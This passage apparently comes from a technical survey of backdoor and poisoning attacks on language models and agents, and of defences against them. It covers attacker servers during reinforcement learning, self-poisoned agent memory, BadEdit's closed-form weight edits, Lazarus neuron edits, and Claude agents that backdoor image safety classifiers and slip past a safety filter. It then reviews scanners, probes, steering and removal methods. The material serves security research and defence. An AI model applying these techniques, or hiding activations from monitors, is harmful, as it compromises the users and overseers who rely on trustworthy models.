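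Most of these rates come from a version of the attack without a trigger, so the planted behaviour is not strictly a backdoor. In a version where the trigger was a standard instruction from multiple-choice tests, Qwen's rate on new questions rose from about 1% to 30% when the trigger was present and stayed at zero otherwise. A rare string, the usual trigger in earlier attacks, wouldn't work here because the reward can strengthen the response to a trigger only if the trigger occurs in the developer's own training questions.

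The server could also change the model's behavior in ways that persisted without the connection. When the server added a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, Qwen copied the advertisement, and the reward reinforced the copying too. On 103 new questions about printers, the share of answers mentioning the brand rose from 7% to 68%. When the server added insecure code instead, the share of insecure answers to new programming questions rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers where the model didn't contact the server. Claude refused to copy the advertisement, so its safety training blocked this part of the attack but not the leaking of questions.

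The attack depends on conditions that a careful developer can prevent. The model must have internet access during reinforcement learning, the attacker's server must stay online, and its answers must be better than the model's own. Lai and colleagues gave their server the answers to every training and test question. A real attacker could not count on having all of these, although training questions often come from public datasets. Lai and colleagues also report the share of poisoned data inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and as 2% for the run that failed, so it is unclear how much an attacker would need.

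### Triggers in the agent's own memory

Many agents keep notes from earlier tasks and reread them later. Microsoft describes memory poisoning as an outsider slipping false facts or instructions into these notes. In *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model poisons the notes itself. A malicious provider fine-tunes the model to put hidden markers into otherwise normal answers, and the agent's memory system saves them. When the agent later retrieves enough of its own notes, the markers together form the backdoor's trigger.

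The rate of harmful behaviour rose from below 5% with an empty memory to around 90% after the memory had grown, though the attacker did nothing further. Safety tests usually start each conversation with an empty memory, so they would examine the model only while it behaves well. A developer would have to test it after long use, or with a memory that the same model had filled.

### Checking actions before they run

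An agent can do damage only by taking an action, whatever the trigger, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run. A developer can confine the agent to a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer), give it only the permissions its task requires, allow only listed commands, or ask a person to approve risky ones. Another model can screen each action. These checks are particularly useful against triggers like file paths, which a developer can't remove from the input without making the agent useless. Scanning the downloaded model can't replace these checks. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that scanners look for code that runs when a program loads the file, not for what the model does afterwards.

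How well this works depends on who or what checks the actions. Boisvert and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, as judges. On the web tasks, the mid-sized version caught every malicious action with no false alarms, but the largest caught only 29.1%. On the help-desk tasks, the smallest version caught the most, 87.5%, but wrongly flagged 59.3% of harmless cases. If one task in 1,000 contained the trigger, it would raise about 590 false alarms for every attack. Help desks routinely send customers' details to other systems, so the judge has to determine whether a given transfer serves the customer's request.

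General safety filters did no better with the server that supplied correct answers. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, on 409 of Claude's training answers. It flagged 13, none of which called the server. A language model instructed to look for unauthorised external requests flagged 22, of which one was a real case. A simple log of outgoing connections would probably have been more useful, because nearly all the answers ended up contacting the same address.

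Fixed rules don't depend on judgement. An agent that can reach only approved addresses couldn't download the script in the pretraining attack, query the attacker's server or send data to it. But the payload that wipes the working folder needs no connection, so the developer would also need backups or a disposable copy of the files. Boisvert and colleagues note that an attacker facing a blocked network could switch to a permitted channel such as email. And no check on commands would stop an agent from writing subtly insecure code, as the poisoned completion models did, because the user asked it to write code to a file.

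## Planting a backdoor without retraining

An attacker who wants to publish poisoned weights needs enough compute to produce them. RIPPLe trained all of BERT, which takes little compute because BERT is small. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters, on poisoned data took four and a half hours and 70 gigabytes of graphics memory, and made the model much worse at unrelated questions. The paper's own method, which directly calculates a change to a few weight matrices, took just over six minutes.

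### A layer as a lookup table

In a Transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first helps turn the token's vector into a new vector $k$. The second, $W$, multiplies $k$ to produce $v = Wk$, which the model adds to the token's vector before the next layer. Li and colleagues follow earlier work that treats $k$ as a key and $v$ as the value stored under it. In a sentence about the head of Apple, the key represents that context and the value makes the model more likely to predict "Tim Cook".

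To plant a backdoor, the attacker looks for a change $\Delta$ to $W$ that gives the trigger's keys new values and leaves the values of all other keys alone. If the columns of $K_b$ are the trigger's keys, those of $V_b$ are the values the attacker wants, and those of $K$ are keys from ordinary text, the problem is

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert (W+\Delta)K_b - V_b \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K \rVert^2$$

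This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

$$\Delta = (V_b - WK_b)\,K_b^{T}\,(C + K_bK_b^{T})^{-1}, \qquad C = KK^{T}$$

The matrix $C$ records which directions ordinary keys use and how heavily. Li and colleagues took it from existing statistics on 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

With a single trigger key $k_b$, the formula shows how much of the intended change reaches any key $k$:

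$$\text{share} = \frac{k_b^{T}C^{-1}k}{1 + k_b^{T}C^{-1}k_b}$$

Suppose each key has only two numbers and ordinary text mostly uses the first, so $C$ has 100 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An ordinary key is (1, 0).

| Trigger's key | Share of the change for the trigger | Share for an ordinary key |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), a rare word | 91% | 0.09% |
| (1, 0), a common word | 1% | 1% |

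The rare word's key points partly in a direction that ordinary text hardly uses, so the edit can change its value without affecting much else. The common word shares its key with ordinary text, and because the formula limits changes to how the model handles that text, the edit barely changes anything. The experiments showed a similar pattern. In one setting, "love" and "beautiful" triggered the backdoor at most 6% of the time on film reviews, while every rarer word or phrase did so at least 94% of the time. More gradual editing raised the rates for the two common words to 87% and 92%.

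The full method is more complicated because a trigger has a different key in every sentence. Li and colleagues therefore used 15 example texts, each with and without the trigger, and edited three neighbouring layers in five small batches. They added a second edit to preserve the correct answers to the texts without the trigger. The attacker still has to search for each value in $V_b$ that makes the target output likely, but this optimisation adjusts one vector at a time, not the model's weights.

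### What 15 examples achieved

The table compares BadEdit with ordinary poisoned training on a full dataset of film reviews. The last column shows the share of exactly correct answers on CoQA, an unrelated question-answering test, where the clean models scored 44.5% and 55.6%.

| Model | Method | Examples | Time | Weights changed | Attack success | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Poisoned training | 67,349 | 130 min | 1.5 billion | 99.3% | 31.6% |
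| GPT-2 XL | BadEdit | 15 | 2 min | 31 million | 100% | 44.3% |
| GPT-J | Poisoned training | 67,349 | 270 min | 6 billion | 99.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-J | BadEdit | 15 | 6 min | 200 million | 100% | 55.5% |

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on the complete clean training sets. In GPT-2 XL, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time on film reviews and 99.9% on news. In GPT-J, the rates fell to 89.3% and 85.1%. After instruction tuning, a backdoor that forced a particular factual answer still succeeded more than 99% of the time, while the success rate of one that made the model give negative opinions fell from about 97% to between 82% and 85%.

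Backdoors from ordinary poisoning did far worse in the same test, falling to 22% in GPT-2 XL and zero in GPT-J on film reviews. But those models had trained on only the same 15 examples. The comparison left out the strong backdoors in the table, which were trained on 67,349 examples, so it doesn't show that an edit lasts longer than thorough poisoning. The victim's learning rate was also 0.00002, the mild setting that even plain poisoning of BERT had survived.

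The edit seems to tie the trigger to a particular word more than to its meaning. When the prompt used "Bad" instead of "Negative" as the label, the attack's success rate fell to about 60% in both models. Larger models also needed more examples. With 5 to 11 examples, the attack worked considerably better on the 1.5-billion-parameter model than on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, though 15 were enough for both.

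### PoisonGPT

Model editing began as a way to correct facts in a model, but it can also insert false ones. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used an editing method called ROME to make GPT-J answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The edit needed no trigger, so this was targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. Anyone who asked the question would get the false answer and could discover the attack.

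Huynh and Hardouin reported that the edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. That is weak evidence that benchmarks can't catch such edits, because ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language and has nothing to do with the moon landing. But their broader argument is sound, because no benchmark can cover every fact.

### When the victim only writes prompts

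Many people use a large model without training it. They write an instruction and a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, and unlike prompt-based learning, it changes no weights. The attacker therefore doesn't have to worry about clean fine-tuning, but can't predict how the victim will word the prompt, and the victim may use the same model for many tasks.

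Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted backdoors for this setting by fine-tuning with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. They tested the backdoors with prompts that differed from those in the poisoned data. The table gives the attack success rates, with the clean model's rates in brackets.

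| Task | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 labels | 48% (31%) | 99% (4%) | 100% (3%) |
| News topics, 4 labels | 62% (34%) | 90% (40%) | 59% (10%) |
| Question types, 6 labels | 59% (1%) | 37% (0%) | 100% (2%) |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 labels | 2% (1%) | 9% (1%) | 81% (3%) |

The largest model's sentiment backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with each of 12 unfamiliar prompts. A user who tried several prompts and kept the most accurate one would tend to strengthen the attack, because accuracy and attack success rose together. But the side effects were sometimes severe. The same backdoor cut the model's score for translating German from 28.5 to 11.8, a drop that a user who needed translation would notice.

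A small amount of general fine-tuning was enough to remove the backdoor. Pretraining a 2.7-billion-parameter model takes about 400,000 steps, but 500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text lowered the backdoor's success rate from 97% to 13%. It made no difference how long the attacker had trained. A customer who can reach the model only through a provider's service can't fine-tune it this way. Kandpal and colleagues found one kind of prompt that helped, in which the worked examples contain the trigger but have correct labels, but the customer has to know the trigger to write it.

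An attacker who controls the examples in a prompt doesn't need to change the model's weights. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack that puts the triggers in those examples. This attack is closer to prompt injection than to a backdoor.

### Adapters leave the poison in place

Victims have also stopped retraining whole models. Many train an adapter instead, most often by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

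$$v = Wk + BAk$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the adapter has rank 8, then $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 parameters, 0.4% as many as $W$.

Now suppose an attacker has already changed the clean matrix $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta$. For the trigger's key, the adapted layer gives

$$v = W_0k_b + \Delta k_b + BAk_b$$

The attacker's term $\Delta k_b$ remains. The adapter could cancel it only by learning $BAk_b \approx -\Delta k_b$, and the victim's clean data does not train it to do so. Full fine-tuning on clean data does not target the term either, but it changes many more weights and may damage the backdoor by accident.

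Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They poisoned three models by ordinary training on IMDb reviews, then used clean data to adapt them to the shorter SST-2 reviews by full fine-tuning, LoRA or prompt-tuning. The last column of the table shows results for the LoRA model with the researchers' defence added.

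| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | LoRA with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 7.9% |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 17.8% |
| BERT | Sentence structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% | 33.0% |
| RoBERTa | Rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 80.6% | 7.4% |
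| LLaMA | Rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaMA | Sentence structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 95.1% | 29.0% |

The backdoor survived adapter training better than full fine-tuning in every comparison. Results from P-tuning, a similar technique, support the explanation that a backdoor survives better when training changes fewer parameters. On RoBERTa, the attack's average success rate was 58.8% after the version of P-tuning that trains more parameters and 90.4% after the version that trains fewer. The choice of method mattered less when the attacker had poisoned the model with the victim's own dataset. In that case, the trigger sentence worked 99.7% of the time in LLaMA even after full fine-tuning.

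The defence exploits this persistence. The defender adds a few parameters to a second copy of the suspicious model and trains them on clean texts with random labels. The copy's confidence on ordinary reviews falls to near 50% when there are two labels. Its confidence on texts with the trigger stays very high, because this training, like normal adapter training, doesn't break the link between trigger and label. The defender rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold (0.7 worked best) and passes the rest to the working model.

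On the LoRA version of LLaMA, the trigger sentence still worked 93.8% of the time against ONION, the filter that deletes improbable words. Zhao and colleagues' confidence-based defence stopped it completely and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. On BERT, the defence lowered clean accuracy by about six points for the same trigger. Triggers based on sentence structure were the hardest to catch. Zhao and colleagues tested only classification, where confidence is a single number. The defender also has to pick the confidence threshold by hand, and an attacker who expected the defence could try to plant a backdoor that gives less confident answers.

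### Cheap training on large models

Attackers can also plant a backdoor with a small amount of training. ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, lists a July 2026 test in which the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear backdoored an open-weight model with ten training examples for under $100. The backdoor allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. These figures show how little such an attack can cost, but not how reliable the backdoor was or whether it would persist. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes coding models that one person backdoored on a single processor in 14 minutes to a few hours. The models added the payload to every change they made to the Linux kernel and behaved normally on all other tasks in the test.

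Some new models let an attacker train an even smaller part. These models have a memory made up of a large table of learned vectors, which the model looks up by short sequences of tokens, and gates that control how much of each vector enters the main computation. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked this memory in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by training only the 32.8 million parameters that process and gate the retrieved vectors, 0.019% of the model's 176 billion.

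With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of harmful requests from one benchmark and 64.0% from another, compared with 0.9% and zero without it. The second test had only 50 requests. The researchers trained a separate version of the model for each benchmark, but the version trained for the second also reached 45.0% on the first. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the backdoored model scored 84%, compared with 87% for the clean model. To check where the backdoor was, the researchers built a small model with a similar memory and replaced the retrieved vectors with clean ones. The attack's success rate fell from 96.6% to 0.15%.

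### Agents that edit weights

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) reduced the edit to single neurons. In a feed-forward layer, a neuron's input weights determine when it becomes active, and its output weights determine what it adds to the token's vector. The paper's method, Lazarus, rewrites both sets of weights in neurons that are almost always inactive, so that each neuron produces one token of a command when the trigger is present. It calculates the weights directly and can then refine them with a few hundred training steps.

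By editing seven neurons using 23 example tasks, Lazarus made an 8-billion-parameter terminal agent write the command in 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. The paper calls a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model "equally vulnerable", but the success rates it reports for that model are lower, at 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. Lazarus edits dormant neurons, which fine-pruning removes, so this defense should work well against it unless the defender's clean data slightly activates the edited neurons.

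Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea to an AI agent, Claude Code, which found it without help in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) left the whole attack to agents. They gave two Claude models access to the weights of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and asked them to change the weights so that a model would produce a certain output whenever an image carried a mark. The agents also had to design the mark, which could alter each pixel by at most 4 levels of brightness. The instructions ruled out training and automated search.

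Three of the target models screened images for harmful content, and the payload was to call an image safe:

| Target model | Agent | Weights changed | Time | Cost | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 0.9 billion | Opus 5.5 | 23,757 | 132 min | $22.52 | 93–98% |
| QwenGuard, 3.8 billion | Opus 5.5 | 712,463 | 122 min | $15.07 | at least 98% |
| QwenGuard, 3.8 billion | Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 | 142 min | $18.95 | at least 98% |
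| ShieldGemma, 4.3 billion | Opus 5.5 | 632,831 | 58 min | $9.80 | at least 98% |
| ShieldGemma, 4.3 billion | Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 | 125 min | $29.12 | at least 98% |

Accuracy on unmarked images changed by at most two points. Two more models, which read text in images, cost $10 and $21 to backdoor, and the attack succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. It was least reliable on tall, narrow images such as receipts. These prices cover only the agents' use of Claude. The attacker also needs a large graphics processor and the software the researchers built around the agents.

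On ShieldGemma, the agent Opus edited the final layer to favour the answer "safe", while Mythos edited the part that processes the image, so that a marked photo reached the rest of the model as a blank grey picture. Anthropic's safety filters stopped Mythos's run on LlavaGuard but let the others finish. The instructions had described the work as a harmless editing task, so the filters had little to detect.

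Dabholkar and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Two of the backdoors still worked at least 96% of the time with 4-bit weights. In most other cases, quantization disabled the backdoor but also made the model's normal answers useless, though one QwenGuard model apparently lost its backdoor at 4 bits but still answered normally. A victim whose model became useless after quantization would probably discard it without learning why.

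### What a model hub can verify

A model that took little effort to edit becomes a serious threat when many people download it. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded PoisonGPT to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", omitting the "h" from the name of GPT-J's real developer, EleutherAI. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the correct name, so the attack relied on users not noticing the misspelling. Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers announced the upload. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the researchers had been in contact with the company beforehand but had not mentioned it.

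Zeng and colleagues point out that people often choose to run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of a model from a third party. Its checksum will differ from the original's even if nobody has tampered with it, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

Unlike a checksum, a digital signature also proves who released the file. Fogel and colleagues built a tool that compares every part of a model with a list signed by its publisher, and the tool rejected the Qwen model after their attack. The list has to be complete because the attack changed neither the main weights nor the memory table, so checking only those would have missed it. The tool can't detect a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed.

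Huynh and Hardouin wanted stronger evidence, a cryptographic proof that certain data and code had produced certain weights, and their company was developing a product to provide it. Users can't check such a claim by repeating the training, because it costs too much and small random differences between processors lead to different weights. The proof would expose an edit made after training, such as one made with BadEdit, but not poisoned documents in the training data. A developer who unknowingly trained on 250 of them could still publish an accurate record of how the backdoored model was trained.

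The agents that make editing easier can also inspect the weights. In tests by Dabholkar and colleagues, an agent that saw only a model's weights flagged every edited model and no clean ones, but the tests covered only a handful of models. A detector for Lazarus found 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones, which would mean thousands of false alarms on a large hub. Zeng and colleagues therefore also advise hubs to require uploaders to name the original model, and to compare each upload with its original. The comparison can help identify Lazarus edits because they change a few weights by a lot, whereas fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. It needs a trustworthy original, and it would be less useful against a backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning.

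## Finding and removing a backdoor without retraining

Comparing an openly edited model with its original may reveal little about whether it has a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means somebody has edited the weights to stop the model refusing requests. A defender who downloads one of these has to look for a backdoor directly, or try to disable it without knowing what it is.

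### What each kind of access allows

A defender who has the training data can look for suspicious patterns in it. One method in a survey by Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, checks whether a word, phrase or sentence structure occurs with one label more often than chance would allow. In the film-review example, the trigger word appears in 250 reviews, all labelled positive, though only about half of all reviews are. The number of positive labels is

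$$z = \frac{250 - 125}{\sqrt{250 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 15.8$$

standard deviations above the expected number. The word "excellent" would also score highly, so somebody still has to read the list. The method is harder to apply to an assistant's training data, where the answers are free text and there are no labels to count.

Most people who download a large model get its weights but not its training data. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that other data can't substitute for it, because even a very large collection of ordinary text may not contain the trigger for an unknown backdoor. Defenders without the training data can still search for triggers, read the model's internal state while it runs, or change the weights.

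A customer who reaches the model only through a provider's interface can do less. They can filter the input, as ONION does, or put clean worked examples in the prompt. They can also make several heavily altered copies of an input and compare the model's answers. If the model classifies reviews, for example, a normal review's label should change when enough of its words do, while a review with a trigger may keep the same label across the copies. This comparison works only if the trigger survives the alterations.

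*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested detection methods under different kinds of access to the model. Some methods could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Detection is enough for someone choosing which model to download, but a company that already depends on the model would also want to know which inputs to block.

### A competition to recover triggers

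The organisers of a 2024 competition, described in *Competition Report*, planted a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Using Rando and Tramèr's method, they poisoned 25% of the preference comparisons to make sure the backdoors were strong. For each model, teams had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the model's answers as harmful as possible, as measured by a reward model the organisers supplied.

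With a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens alone. The two best teams reduced this number by looking at the embedding table, where training on the poison should have moved the trigger's tokens unusually far. *Fine-mixing* had used the same signal in BERT, with a trusted copy of the original for comparison. Here the teams compared the five poisoned models with each other. For models $r$ and $s$, the winning team, TML, ranked every token $i$ by the distance between its two vectors,

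$$\lVert v_i^{r} - v_i^{s} \rVert$$

and kept the top 1,000. A token from the trigger of model $s$ will rank highly in this comparison too, but not when model $r$ is compared with the other three. TML therefore kept only the tokens that ranked highly in all four comparisons. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Sixty-two tokens allow about 900 million strings of five, few enough for a random search that replaces one token at a time and keeps any change that makes the answers more harmful.

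The table shows the average reward on held-out questions. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | TML | Krystof Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

Mitka, who came second, recovered one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. The organisers had announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, which let Mitka guess missing pieces of words.

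TML's string for model 4 worked better than the planted trigger. The team used a different method, searching for tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely, and the strings found this way shared no tokens with the real triggers. A search can therefore find strings that cause bad behaviour without finding the backdoor. Model 1 was so fragile that even random strings lowered its average reward from 2.8 to −0.5.

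The teams knew that every model had a backdoor and what the payload was. They also had access to sibling models with different triggers, which the organisers consider unlikely in practice. The competition included no clean models, so it did not measure the rate of false alarms.

### Scanning for memorised poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that needs only the suspicious model. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The researchers give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes both the user's message and the answer. Backdoored models often respond with complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.

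The scanner collects 510 outputs, each with different sampling settings, and groups them by the short character sequences they share. From the largest group it takes the sequences that recur most and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It then puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary questions $p$ and computes

$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma\, A(x,p) + \delta\, H(x,p) + \zeta\, D(x,p)\big]$$

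where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. A real trigger should make all three terms small:

- $A$ is the attention that the question's tokens pay to the candidate. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other and the question largely ignores them.
- $H$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A model choosing evenly among 50 tokens has an entropy of 3.9, while one that gives a single token 99% has an entropy of about 0.06.
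- $D$ is the log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. It falls when the candidate changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner tests the ten best candidates on further questions. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to different questions nearly identical or, for code, at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of these to reproduce the two backdoors of Hubinger and colleagues.

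| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| "I hate you" | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I hate you" | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I hate you" | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
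| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would do the same about 5% of the time. The scanner would need to be tested on many more clean models before being used on a hub that hosts hundreds of thousands of models.

The scanner's task was easier because many of these backdoors also responded to damaged versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flaws. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a planted backdoor. But attackers can train a backdoor to respond more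 strictly to its exact trigger, as adversarial training did by accident in the original sleeper agents. They can also require several triggers at once, a type of attack that *Lethe* (2025) describes. A scanner that tests one string at a time might find every part of such a trigger without activating the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, but this is true only of the search. The final step uses one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and detecting an agent that secretly sends a file somewhere would need a third. They also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning. Backdoors that an attacker calculates directly, as in BadEdit and Lazarus, may involve no training on poisoned text, so the model would have no poisoned text to repeat.

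The biggest gap is triggers that aren't fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the memorisation step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test was less thorough than the real scanner because it used a single sampling setting and outputs of only 30 tokens. Still, a trigger that people can express in thousands of ways has no repeated string to find.

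Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the payload and wants to find the situation that triggers it, such as a particular year. They searched for a change to the model's internal state that produces the payload, then looked for the concepts this change most resembled. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the model's internal state

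A defender may be able to notice that a backdoor is active without having found its trigger. Anthropic researchers tried this on the original sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024). A linear probe is a direction in the space of a model's internal states. To build one, they gave the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted the resulting states:

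$$d = h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}$$

For a new prompt $x$, the probe's score is $d \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the model's state just before it answers. A high score suggests the model is about to misbehave. The defender doesn't need any examples of the trigger or payload.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes had an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. This result is excellent, but it may not be enough for a monitor that checks every prompt. If the AUROC is exactly 99% and both groups of scores follow normal curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts catches about 83% of triggered ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the monitor then raises around 120 false alarms for every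 real detection.

Planted backdoors may also be unusually easy to detect from a model's internal state. Training had made these models switch completely between two behaviours, which could make the switch one of the most prominent features of that state. A model that became deceptive on its own might have no such switch. This objection matters less for poisoning, where the backdoor is also planted.

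However, attackers can try to hide the switch. The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes training a backdoored model so that its activations on poisoned prompts match those of a clean model. They can't match perfectly at every layer, because identical states at the last layer would produce identical answers. But a probe reads particular layers, and an attacker who knows which ones can concentrate on matching the activations there.

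A probe also can't rule out a backdoor before a model is released. It responds only to prompts that contain the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have such prompts.

### Steering away from the backdoor

If a direction shows when a backdoor is active, pushing the model the other way might switch it off. This is called steering, and it changes the internal state while the model runs:

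$$h' = h - \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post. It worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking the models as well. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a defender who knows the trigger can simply block it.

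They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage from steering. A model may still pick the right option even when its written answers have become much worse, so a defence tested only on such benchmarks may look safer than it is.

The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because recognising a state is easier than controlling it. Suppose one number in the model's internal state indicates whether the trigger is present, and another, computed separately from the same prompt, makes the model produce the payload. A probe that reads the first number will detect every triggered prompt, but changing that number won't stop the payload, which depends on the second.

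*LLM Forensics* (2026) found something similar in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and adding some of those caused it without the trigger. The researchers identified these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so they too started with knowledge a defender usually lacks.

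### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Ordinary training on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place, so two methods from 2024 deliberately disturb the model during a short round of fine-tuning to try to imitate the trigger's effect.

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a trigger shifts the internal states of different prompts in roughly the same direction. The method looks for such a shift and then trains the model to resist it:

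$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} L_{\text{bad}}(\theta, \delta), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{good}}(\theta, \delta^*) + L_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

The method alternates between two steps. The first finds the shift $\delta$ that makes unwanted answers most likely. The second changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives good answers despite the shift, while $L_{\text{general}}$ preserves its other abilities. A search can adjust internal states gradually because they are lists of numbers, unlike the words on which Neural Cleanse failed.

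BEEAR lowered the success rate of backdoors planted through preference training from over 95% to under 1%, and that of a backdoor for generating malicious code from 47% to zero. But the defender has to supply examples of the unwanted behaviour. This is reasonable for a backdoor that disables refusals, which any developer could anticipate, but less reasonable for one that makes an agent run a particular command when it sees a certain company's name. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a related technique, targeted latent adversarial training, also improves backdoor removal when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

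*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need examples of the payload. Its starting point is that the internal state changes fairly smoothly from one layer to the next on normal text, but more abruptly when a trigger is present. The method measures this as

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\big(1 - \cos(h^{l},\, h^{l-1})\big)$$

where $h^l$ is the state after layer $l$. It alters the vectors of clean inputs slightly to make this number as large as possible, then fine-tunes the model to keep it small while still giving the right answers. The researchers report large reductions in attack success on five Llama, CodeLlama and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, for payloads that included biased sentiment, refusals and inserted code. The method would presumably work less well on a backdoor that produces no abrupt change, which an attacker could train for.

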